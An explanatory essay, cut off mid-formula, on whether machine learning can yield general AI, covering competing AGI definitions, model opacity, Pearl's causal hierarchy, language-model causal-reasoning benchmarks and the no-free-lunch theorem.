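# Whether machine learning can lead to general AI, and the demand to explain what it learns

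## Learned models, narrow and general competence, and opacity

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programmers choose a general form for a program and let a procedure adjust the details until the outputs match a body of examples, instead of writing out the rules themselves. The idea is nearly as old as the computer. In 1958 the researcher R. M. Friedberg observed that anyone who wanted a machine to practise a profession would have to either turn the profession into an exact science or build a machine that could work without exact instructions. For some decades the field mostly took the first approach, encoding human knowledge in explicit rules and databases. Machine learning revived in the 1980s and had almost no competing approaches by the late 2010s, as the AI researcher François Chollet recounts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

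The success of machine learning has left two questions in dispute. One is whether fitting programs to examples can ever produce general intelligence, or only competence at particular tasks. The other is whether systems should make decisions about loans, medical treatment, benefits or liberty when nobody can explain those decisions.

### Fitting a function to data

Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record gives the borrower's income, the share of that income that went on existing debts, and whether the borrower repaid. The bank wants a function that takes an applicant's income and debt share and returns the probability of repayment. A simple choice is:

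score = a + b × income + c × debt share

probability of repayment = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The second line converts the score, which can be any number, into a number between 0 and 1. The letters a, b and c are the parameters, the numbers that the function's form doesn't fix, and training is the search for good values of them. It can start anywhere, say at a = 0, b = 0.05 and c = −4, with income in thousands of dollars. For a borrower who earned 40,000 dollars and spent half of it on debts, the score is 0 + 2 − 2 = 0, which gives a probability of 50%. If that borrower repaid, a slightly larger b or a c slightly closer to zero would have made the prediction more accurate, so the procedure shifts the parameters a little in that direction. It does the same for the other records and repeats the process until no small change reduces the total error. If it stops at a = −1, b = 0.08 and c = −3, the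 same borrower scores −1 + 3.2 − 1.5 = 0.7, which gives a probability of about 67%.

The result is a learned model, a function from inputs to outputs whose parameters come from data rather than a programmer's judgement. The bank already knows what happened to its past borrowers, so a good match to the records is of little use in itself. A function with enough parameters could reproduce every past outcome and still be useless for the next applicant. The bank needs the model to generalise, which means performing well on cases outside the training data. To measure this, the bank sets aside 2,000 records at random, trains the model on the other 8,000, and counts its errors on the 2,000.

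That count is a fair forecast of future errors only if future applicants come from the training distribution, the range and frequency of cases from which the bank drew its data. Chollet calls handling "new points from a known distribution" local generalisation. If the bank opens branches in a region where most people are self-employed, or a recession begins, the function will still return 67% for the same two inputs. That figure may still be about right, but no test will have shown that it is. Even in good times, the records are incomplete because the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

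Neural networks, the kind of learned model behind most recent AI, apply the same principle on a far larger scale. They chain simple functions in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and the largest have many billions of parameters. (The computer scientist Adnan Darwiche contrasts functions of this sort with models of how the world works.)

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Any text supplies its own training examples, since the word that follows is the right answer. To write, the program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers or sequences of actions and a rule scores them, for example by whether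 code passes its tests or which of two replies a human rater prefers. Training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. This takes the model beyond imitation, because an attempt can score well without resembling any text that a person wrote. When the data include much of the internet and a great many scored tasks, it is also hard to say which questions lie outside the training distribution, a boundary that was clear for the bank.

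### What counts as general intelligence

Narrow competence is good performance on the tasks and conditions a system was trained or built for, with little carry-over to others. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Most of the dispute concerns general intelligence in the sense of an ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, about as well as people do.

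Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, stresses that a system's breadth is separate from its level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were broad but barely articulate. Breadth also comes in degrees. Chollet ranks broad generalisation above local generalisation, and extreme generalisation above both. A system with broad generalisation copes with situations its makers did not foresee across a whole field, such as driving or housework. A system with extreme generalisation copes with entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything before. In 2019 he thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation.

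Several groups have tried to turn "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, into something more exact, and they have ended up measuring different things. Legg and Hutter started from some seventy existing definitions and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

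The intelligence Υ of an agent π is a weighted sum, over all environments, of the reward V that the agent can expect to collect in each one, with less weight given to more complex environments. An environment μ is anything computable that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. Its Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight.

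Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor to justify the mathematics. Favouring simple environments puts Deep Blue near the bottom of the ranking, below a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have worked well, because chess is one fairly complex environment among countless simpler ones. No program can compute K exactly, so anyone who wants to apply the measure has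 to approximate it.

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by counting skills, however many, because with unlimited data or enough built-in knowledge, developers can bring a system to any level of skill at one task and still leave it helpless at the next. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks, after allowing for built-in knowledge, experience, and how far the test differs from the practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. By this definition, when a neural network is trained to play a game, any intelligence belongs to the training procedure, and the finished network is its product. Chollet offers the definition as a guide for research rather than as the only correct one, and he designed the ARC puzzle tests to go with it.

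OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't cover how a system acquired its abilities or how quickly it could gain new ones. Testing whether a system meets it would require evidence about jobs, for which benchmark scores are at best a proxy. OpenAI has since used the term more loosely. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) kept AGI as the company's mission without restating what it means, and Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

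The last of the four comes from psychology. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, count for 10% each, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI. As of October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though stronger models have appeared since. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, which make processing speed count for as much as the ability to retain anything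 at all. This objection affects the partial scores more than the definition, since a zero on any ability rules out AGI however the abilities are weighted.

An imagined system, Clerk, shows how widely the four can differ. At enormous cost, a company has trained Clerk on complete records of most occupations, and it does the work unsupervised and better than the people it replaces. Its parameters never change after training, and it retains nothing between tasks, so clients give it the relevant files each time. To add an occupation missing from the records, the company needs a million worked examples and a new training run. In a simple unfamiliar game, Clerk makes the same useless moves in the hundredth round as in the first.

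If those occupations make up most economically valuable work, Clerk is AGI by the definition in OpenAI's Charter. It is not AGI by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, because its zero for memory storage caps its score at 90%. Chollet would credit it with little intelligence, since nearly all its skill came from the data the company supplied. Legg and Hutter's formula would also give it a poor score, because simple games carry so much of the weight, though the formula sets no threshold for calling a system "general". A program that could learn any trade in an afternoon, but had so far learned only two, would do far better than Clerk on Chollet's measure but fail OpenAI's test.

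The same disagreement has arisen over real systems. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the research firm Forrester classed Astra as an early form of competent AGI, while conceding that its learning lasts only for a session. The AGI Society held that the published evidence did not yet support the claim. They differed partly over evidence, but more evidence would not have settled the disagreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that rival definitions of AGI generally describe different quantities, rather than several estimates of one. Its scoring of the definitions is one author's work, which nobody else has yet checked, but the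 Clerk example supports the argument without it.

### Three sources of opacity

Anyone who can multiply can trace the borrower's 67% to an income and a debt share. A network with a billion parameters also uses only arithmetic, and its owner can inspect every step, but those steps do not provide a reason that a person could follow.

People also call systems opaque for other reasons. Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in a 2016 article on which much of the later literature relies, and *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises them. Concealment occurs when a developer keeps the data or the code from outsiders. Technical illiteracy occurs when an observer lacks the training needed to understand the system. Cognitive mismatch remains even when the data and code are open and the observer is trained, because optimisation over a huge number of dimensions does not proceed in steps that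 match human reasoning. The bank's formula could be opaque to an applicant because it is secret or because the applicant lacks the mathematics, but not because of cognitive mismatch. A large network can still be opaque through mismatch when its developer publishes every parameter.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes in adapting Burrell's scheme to government oversight. A court can order a bank to disclose its formula, and an applicant can hire an expert, but neither step helps when the experts who built the system cannot follow it either. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) proposes building systems that can explain themselves, as a remedy for both illiteracy and mismatch. This is optimistic for mismatch, because an explanation simple enough to follow may leave out what actually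 produced the output. Some researchers would rather avoid the problem by using readable models, whose form is simple enough for a person to follow. In the chapters ahead, "opaque" without qualification means opaque through mismatch, where people cannot trace the outputs to reasons they can follow, even with full access.

A complete account of how a network computes its outputs would still not explain why training produced that network rather than another. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this problem learning opacity, distinguishes it from prediction opacity, and attributes it partly to features that neural-network training shares with complex systems in nature. One of these features is sensitivity to initial conditions, which means that two training runs on the same data can produce different functions if their starting values differ slightly.

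### Why this output, and why the world is so

Suppose the bank adds another input, the number of credit cards an applicant has opened in the past three months, and training gives it a parameter of −0.3 and leaves the other parameters unchanged. An applicant who has an income of 40,000 dollars, spends half of it on debts, and has opened three new cards now scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. This score corresponds to a probability of about 45%, so the bank refuses her because it lends only above 60%.

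The model turned the applicant down because of her new credit cards. Without them, her score would have been 0.7 and she would have got the loan. This explanation of the output is exact and complete, but the formula doesn't show why people with several new cards default more often. The extra borrowing may ruin them, or people who have just lost their jobs may both open cards and miss payments. If job loss is the reason, closing the cards would get her the loan without making her any more able to repay it.

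*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes auditing a model from learning about the world, and finds that current interpretation methods tend to conflate the two. Researchers discover that a model relies on some input, then write as though they had discovered something about patients or borrowers. The paper argues that the individual parameters of a machine-learning model do not represent properties of the thing it predicts. A regulator who suspects discrimination needs to know why the model gave its output, while a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what the treatment will do. The refused applicant may well want both kinds of knowledge, to learn what to change and whether changing it would help.

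The disputes over general AI and opaque decisions both arise because nobody wrote down the rules that learned models follow. Critics who doubt that learning can lead to general intelligence often say that a function can predict well without containing any account of why things happen, and they take its inability to explain as a sign that it lacks such an account. People who demand reasons from a bank or a court may want something else, such as the chance to contest a mistake. Transparency and generality are also separate properties. The loan formula is fully transparent but extremely narrow, and a system with general intelligence might be as hard to read as a brain. Whether the demand for explanations bears on the route to general AI therefore depends a good deal on whether people want to know why things happen or why a particular decision was made.

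## The argument that data alone cannot teach cause and effect

The loan formula in the previous chapter predicted default from an applicant's new credit cards but did not show whether closing them would help her repay. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) built a general argument about machine learning on such gaps in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. He argues that records of what happened, however many, do not determine what would happen if somebody acted differently. People work such things out all the time, so he concludes that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines", which learn only from records.

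### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Questions of association are about what one observation indicates about another, such as how likely a disease is in someone with a certain symptom. He writes the answer as P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where x occurs. Questions of intervention are about the results of actions, such as whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. He writes the answer as P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that somebody sets X to the value x, overriding whatever would normally determine it. Counterfactual questions are about how a past case would have turned out if something had been different. He writes the answer as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. Pearl's example is the salary Joe would have earned if he had finished college, given that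 he left after two years and earns what he does.

The answers can differ widely. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, a chapter by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), shows this with an invented drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and everyone else dies. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients survive and 30% of the others do. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that occurs only in resistant people, so most patients who take it are in the group it helps.

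In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. If a health official gave the drug to everyone because of that comparison, only the resistant quarter would survive. If nobody took it, 40% would. The counterfactual question is what share of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. The answer is about 2%, because nearly all of them lacked resistance.

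Pearl's central claim is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. The hospital's records are enough to calculate the 74% and the 32%. A randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the drug, would yield the 25% and the 40%. A trial cannot yield the 2%, because nobody can go back and give the drug to patients who died without it. Calculating that figure requires knowledge of the mechanism that links resistance, the drug and survival.

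### Same records, different causes

Imagine a sealed box with two lamps, X and Y, each of which is either on (1) or off (0) at every tick of a clock. In an X-first box, a fair coin sets X, and Y then copies X nine times out of ten. In a Y-first box, the coin sets Y, and X copies Y nine times out of ten. The two boxes produce the same records:

| | Y on | Y off |
|---|---|---|
| X on | 0.45 | 0.05 |
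| X off | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A learner that watches either box for a million ticks will find these frequencies and correctly predict that Y is on in 90% of the ticks when X is on. Suppose somebody then switches X on by hand. In an X-first box, Y still copies X, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.9. In a Y-first box, the coin still sets Y, so the same probability is 0.5. More records or a better fit won't help the learner distinguish the boxes, because a perfect fit would only reproduce the table above, which is the same for both.

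An experiment would distinguish the boxes, but experiments leave other questions open. Suppose that a trial assigns a treatment X by a fair coin, and that recovery Y also depends on a hidden trait U, which half the patients have. On one hypothesis, Y = U, so patients with the trait recover and the rest die, whether or not they are treated. On another, Y = X xor U (which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1), so the treatment saves everyone without the trait and kills everyone with it. On both hypotheses, half the treated patients and half the untreated ones recover, so a trial of any size will show no average effect.

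Suppose a patient received the treatment and died. If Y = U, she lacked the trait and would have died anyway. If Y = X xor U, she had the trait and would have lived without the treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues use an equivalent pair of models and point out that blame for the death may depend on which one is true. The ambiguity lasts only while U is hidden. With a blood test for the trait, doctors could run the trial separately on people with and without it, and the two models would predict different results.

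### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such examples are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem is about structural causal models, which consist of background variables with fixed probabilities (the coins and the hidden trait above) and a function for each observed variable that computes it from the background variables and other observed ones. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. One level of the hierarchy "collapses" to a lower one if every model that matches the true model on the lower level also matches it on the higher. They proved that the models in which this happens have measure zero among all structural causal models for a given set of observed variables, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

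The result is strongest for interventions, where every model has a rival with the same observational probabilities but different effects of action. For counterfactuals there are exceptions. If a coin sets X and Y always copies it, experiments settle every counterfactual question about the pair, because no hidden variation remains. Real mechanisms, natural or engineered, need not come from a smooth distribution, so these exceptions may be more common in practice than "measure zero" suggests.

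Observations combined with assumptions may be enough to learn causes, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as proof that nobody can learn causes from observation. Suppose that the hospital had recorded each patient's resistance, and that resistance is the only thing that influences both who gets the drug and who survives. An analyst could then take the survival rate of treated patients at each level of resistance, weight it by that level's share of the population, and add the results. This gives 100% × 0.25 + 0% × 0.75 = 25%, the correct figure for treating everyone. The general formula is Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), summed over the values of z. Pearl notes that no pattern in such data could confirm or refute the assumption, so the answer is only as good as the analyst's prior knowledge. In other settings, researchers can recover parts of a causal diagram from observations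 under fairly mild general assumptions. Some assumption is always necessary, though, and *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) describes the field as requiring assumptions beyond those of associational analysis.

The theorem also concerns exact answers, and data from a lower level can often give partial ones. If 90% of treated patients in a trial recover and 20% of untreated ones do, then at least 70% of patients would recover with the treatment but not without it, whatever the mechanism.

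The theorem is about which facts determine which others, so it applies to people as well as neural networks. A human scientist who had only the records of the lamps could not work out the causes either. Since people do learn about causes, they must either get information from the higher levels or bring their own assumptions. For his argument against machine learning to succeed, Pearl therefore has to give a reason to think that machines can do neither.

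### Functions and models

*Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017) makes a related case with less mathematics. To find a dog in a photograph, a model-based program represents knowledge about dogs and reasons with it. A function-based program instead maps the pixels directly to a label, using a function fitted to examples. Darwiche thought the surprise of the preceding years was how many tasks functions alone could handle.

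He illustrates the difference with a balloon that raises a lever as somebody blows air into it. Anyone can record the amount of air X and the position of the lever Y, and fit a function Y = f(X). The function may predict the lever perfectly, but it doesn't capture the mechanism, and it is no help if someone pinches the balloon. (Darwiche also concludes that functions cannot answer "why" questions, which matters for the demand for explanations.)

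Unlike the lamp watcher's data, the balloon data come from experiments, because blowing is an action, so the function f is right about the effect of blowing harder. But f has no input for pinching. More experiments could supply one, but there is no end to what a person might do to a balloon. Darwiche makes this point with an example from Pearl. A traveller with a map can plan around any road block, while one with a list of turns is lost at the first, and no list of bounded size could cover every combination of closed roads.

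This is a good argument against storing answers one by one. It is weaker against learned functions in general, because a map and a route-finding program together are also a function of bounded size, one that takes road blocks as input and returns turns. Darwiche reserves "function-based" for functions that run quickly without any reasoning, but training might produce a function that contains something like a map. We would need evidence about the internals of real networks to know whether this happens.

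Darwiche attributed the success of neural networks partly to data, computing power and better statistical methods, and partly to a change in what counted as success. Early researchers in machine translation judged a system by how far it fell short of 100% accuracy, since intelligence work was a main application and an error could cause a political crisis. They compared systems with human translators, for instance by having a sentence translated into Russian and back. By 2017 the main application was translating web pages, and readers who knew no French were glad to get the gist, so developers in effect measured how far a system got above 0%. Darwiche called this a positive development, but he complained that people mistook success by the looser standard for success by the original one.

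Darwiche left open how far function fitting could go. He wrote that it depends on which mental abilities correspond to functions compact enough to store and run, and on whether the data and computing power available now, or in ten to twenty years, are enough to estimate them. It also depends on whether approximations are good enough for tasks with strict standards. The history of AI made him cautious. In the 1980s, expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists dictated, seemed to outperform doctors at some diagnoses, but the field then ran into the limits of the method and entered a slump. That history does not prove that function fitting will hit a barrier, and Darwiche, unlike Pearl, offers no proof that one exists. His question can only be settled by pushing function fitting further and seeing what it can do.

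### Do machines only watch?

Pearl's argument rests on three premises:

1. Human-level intelligence requires the ability to answer questions about untried actions and about what would have happened.
2. Answering such a question takes information from its own level or a higher one.
3. Machine-learning systems receive only passive observations, which belong to the level of association.

If all three premises are true, machine learning alone cannot produce human-level intelligence. The premise about passive observation is doubtful, but few people would deny that causal questions are important, and the theorem supports the rule about levels, provided that assumptions count as information.

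Pearl himself qualified this argument. In the same paper, he remarks that children learn the effects of interventions through play, and that AI planners gain this knowledge by carrying out their actions. The first version of the paper says his seven causal tasks are beyond the reach of "current machine learning systems", while another version says "associational learning systems". The narrower wording is much easier to defend, but it no longer covers a system that learns by acting.

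Many systems now learn by acting. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of intervention. When a language model in such training edits a program and the tests then pass, its own edit made the difference, just as the hand on the switch did in the box of lamps. But the model learns only about the actions it tries, in the place where it tries them. It would learn little from a million coding exercises about the effect of banning cigarettes, which was Pearl's example of an intervention that no learning machine had encountered. It still has to generalise from familiar actions to new ones, and learning by acting doesn't guarantee that it can.

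Pearl notes that nobody can re-run an experiment on the same patients without the drug. In a simulator, however, a programmer can save the entire state, including the random numbers, and run the same episode again with a different action. For the treated patient who died, this would amount to holding U fixed and setting X to 0, which answers the counterfactual question directly. This method works only for worlds that people can simulate, and its answers apply to the real world only as far as the simulator resembles it.

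Most of a language model's training data is text, which the model observes passively, but the text includes reports of experiments, descriptions of mechanisms and statements about causes. Suppose a technician writes in her notebook that she switched X on by hand a hundred times and Y came on 91 times. Someone who read that line could identify an X-first box without ever touching a switch. The reader has only observed words, but the words contain information from the level of intervention. People get most of their causal knowledge this way. Hardly anyone who believes that smoking causes cancer has run a study. Pearl's rule about levels still holds, but it does not rule out that a system trained on human writing could learn cause and effect.

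A sceptic can answer that a system might learn to repeat causal statements without being able to combine them or apply them to a new case. Zečević and colleagues made this charge in the title of their 2023 paper, *Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality but Are Not Causal*.

Lampinen and colleagues, also in 2023, argued that a learner could acquire active strategies from passive data. Suppose a model trains on transcripts in which people investigate boxes of lamps by switching on each lamp in turn, noting what the others do, and naming the cause. If somebody connects the model to the switches of an unfamiliar box after training, it may continue the pattern and test the lamps. It would then obtain information from the level of intervention, even though its training was wholly passive.

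### Tests of causal reasoning in language models

A language model can have access to causal information without using it well, so researchers have tried to test how well models use it. Early tests asked about everyday causes. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that such tests confuse causal knowledge with causal reasoning, since a model may get the answer from familiar wording. Researchers disagreed sharply about models' causal abilities. Zečević and colleagues compared the models to parrots, while Kiciman and colleagues subtitled their 2024 article *Opening a New Frontier for Causality*.

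In 2023 Jin and colleagues introduced CLadder, a program that generates formal causal problems. It picks a causal diagram and some probabilities, computes the correct answer, and puts the problem into English as a yes-or-no question. The ten types of question cover all three of Pearl's levels. Replacing the nouns with nonsense words barely changed the models' scores, which seemed to rule out answers from memory. The models available at the time did slightly better than guessing, and Jin and colleagues cautioned that language models might still be far from reasoning reliably about causes. Current reasoning models regularly score above 90% on new questions from the same program.

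Clarke and colleagues doubt that the improvement comes from causal reasoning. Many of the questions about average treatment effects give the probability of the outcome with and without the treatment, so a solver only has to compare the two numbers and check whether the question is about an increase or a decrease. A random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, reached 87% after training on surface features of the questions. Four open models scored between 52% and 64% at first, and all passed 94% after training on 16,000 examples. CLadder's sample questions have circulated widely since 2023, so newer models may well have learned its patterns, but nobody outside the companies that built them can check.

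The same researchers then removed parts of the questions. Removing the background and the causal diagram lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing probabilities made the answers impossible to calculate, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, cutting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to about zero.

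The small loss without the diagram does not establish that the models ignore the diagram when they need it. A statistician without the diagram would guess that the effect points the same way as the association, and in at least two of CLadder's ten types of question that guess is nearly always right. The experiment shows that the test has too few cases like the invented drug, where association and intervention point in opposite directions. The "hard-working" result is stronger evidence against the models, since no competent solver's answer would depend on that word.

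Language models do worse on CounterBench, a separate set of formal counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) cites near-random results from the original 2025 study, and the frontier models that Clarke and colleagues tested in 2026 scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. A random forest trained only on CLadder's surface features did better, at 79.1%, which means that CounterBench contains surface patterns of its own. The language models' scores near 50% could come from an inability to reason or from giving the same answer to nearly every question. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) reviews other research that found models often fall back on real-world facts when a hypothetical premise contradicts what they learned in training.

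A very different test produced much better results. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve AI agents the kind of work statisticians do. For each problem, a program generates a hidden structural causal model, a table of data from it, and a story that describes its causal structure in ordinary language. The agent reads the story, writes and runs code to analyse the table, and submits an answer. Some questions cannot be answered from the structure and the data, and the agent earns the mark for these only by declining to answer. The tasks cover all three of Pearl's levels. Each agent took a 100-task exam modelled on real datasets and a harder 200-task exam, three times each.

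GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks with a definite right or wrong answer in the realistic exam and 90.4% in the hard one. The weakest agent, Gemma 4 26B, passed 59.2% and 47.4%. All twelve agents recovered the causal structure from the story almost perfectly. The most common reasoning error was to treat an effect as calculable when it was not.

In one of the stories, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Nobody has measured how permeable the soil is, although permeability affects both irrigation and erosion. Farmers irrigate only when the subsidy is high enough and the soil is permeable, so the table contains no irrigated field with impermeable soil. Without further assumptions, the average effect of irrigation over all fields cannot be calculated from the table, even though the subsidy looks like a natural experiment because it affects erosion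 only through irrigation. Even models that answered nearly every calculable question correctly declined to answer only about half of the incalculable ones. They were also overconfident about numbers. Astra had the best pass rate in the hard exam but came fourth overall because it estimated its own uncertainty poorly.

Pearl wrote in 2018 that current systems "cannot reason about interventions and retrospection". The results of *CausalDS* are hard to reconcile with that claim for the best agents of 2026. They do not contradict his rule about levels, because the story gives each agent the causal structure, which is what he thought learning machines needed. They show that a system whose abilities come largely from fitting text can combine a causal model with data once it has the model. The exam does not test whether the system could find the model itself. It could also run into the same problem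 as CLadder, because Leban and colleagues have published their generator and future models may learn its patterns.

Other tests remove part of that help. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) contains 174 questions on 139 real datasets, mostly from published research. It grades the choice of research design separately from the calculation, so an agent that chooses a bad design gets no credit for causal judgement even if its calculation is flawless. Leban and colleagues also describe two tests in which agents have to discover the causes themselves. In CausalGame, agents investigate fourteen game worlds through noisy measurements. In CausaLab, they can make only a limited number of interventions in an imaginary laboratory, and must work out its mechanisms and predict new cases.

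## Mathematical arguments that learning cannot be general

Pearl's argument depends on the kind of information a learner receives. Other critics have looked for limits that would apply to any learner, whatever its data. Proof of such a limit would support a sceptic's case better than a poor test score, which a later model could improve on. But a theorem applies to the world only if its assumptions hold there, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

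### No free lunch

Suppose there are three species of mushroom, A, B and C, and each is either safe (S) or poisonous (P). That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions from species to label. A learner sees the labels of A and B and guesses the label of C. One learner, Copier, guesses that C has the same label as B, and another, Contrarian, guesses that it has the opposite label.

| A | B | C | Copier | Contrarian |
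|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | S | S | right | wrong |
| S | S | P | wrong | right |
| S | P | S | wrong | right |
| S | P | P | right | wrong |
| P | S | S | right | wrong |
| P | S | P | wrong | right |
| P | P | S | wrong | right |
| P | P | P | right | wrong |

Both learners are wrong for four of the eight functions, and no other rule would do better. Whatever the labels of A and B, exactly two functions fit them, and those two give C different labels. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s. If every possible function gets equal weight, all learners have the same average error on inputs they have not seen, which is one half when there are two labels.

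The learners have the same spread of errors as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on earlier days. There are 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no errors in one of the eight possible histories, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one.

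The theorem seems to undermine ordinary practice. A bank choosing among candidate models would test them on records it had set aside and keep the one with the fewest errors. By Wolpert's average, keeping the one with the most errors would work equally well on new cases. His *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists who choose between learning methods differently, and concludes that there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

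David Hume raised the underlying problem, known as the problem of induction, in the eighteenth century. Bread has nourished people until now, and everyone expects it to nourish them tomorrow, but Hume argued that neither logic nor experience can justify this expectation. Bread could turn poisonous overnight without any logical contradiction. Arguing that the future has resembled the past before is circular, because it assumes that past experience is a guide to the future. Hume left open that induction might work even though nobody could justify it, whereas Wolpert's average appears to show that it works no better than guessing.

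That appearance comes from the equal weights. If the first 999 of 1,000 mushroom species had all turned out to be safe, two functions would remain, one in which the last species is safe and one in which it is poisonous. Equal weights would make the chance of poison 50%. Giving every function the same weight therefore assumes that observed cases are no evidence about unobserved ones. Wolpert knew this, and never claimed that all methods do equally well in practice. He argued that anyone who prefers other weights has to justify them, because they could favour Contrarian as easily as Copier. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify the equal weights, since his conclusion depends on them, and that he has given no good reason to accept them.

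A weaker result holds without any weights. Every rule that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Every learner must therefore have an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some functions over others. The bank accepted one when it chose a formula with an income term and a debt term. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take such a choice as an input, and that learning theory justifies the methods relative to that choice. With enough records, training will find a formula nearly as good as the best one of that form, but the bank has to judge from what it knows about borrowers whether any formula of that form is good.

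General AI would need a bias that suits a very wide range of problems. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, argue that one bias may suit many problems, because real data have far more structure than a random function would produce. A million random yes-or-no labels would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being described by a program more than ten bits shorter than the list itself. Real labels can often be compressed far more than that. The researchers also found that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields, which suggests that a preference for simple patterns is useful well beyond the problems a network was designed for.

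This is a good reply to the no-free-lunch theorem, but it does not show that learning will succeed, because a pattern may be simple to write down and still take impossibly long to find. The program for a cipher can fit on a page, yet nobody without the key can feasibly predict its output from examples.

### A claimed proof of intractability

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that learning to behave like a person is a problem of this type. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, present or future, and she has to find a program A, no longer than her computer's memory allows, that meets this condition:

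Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

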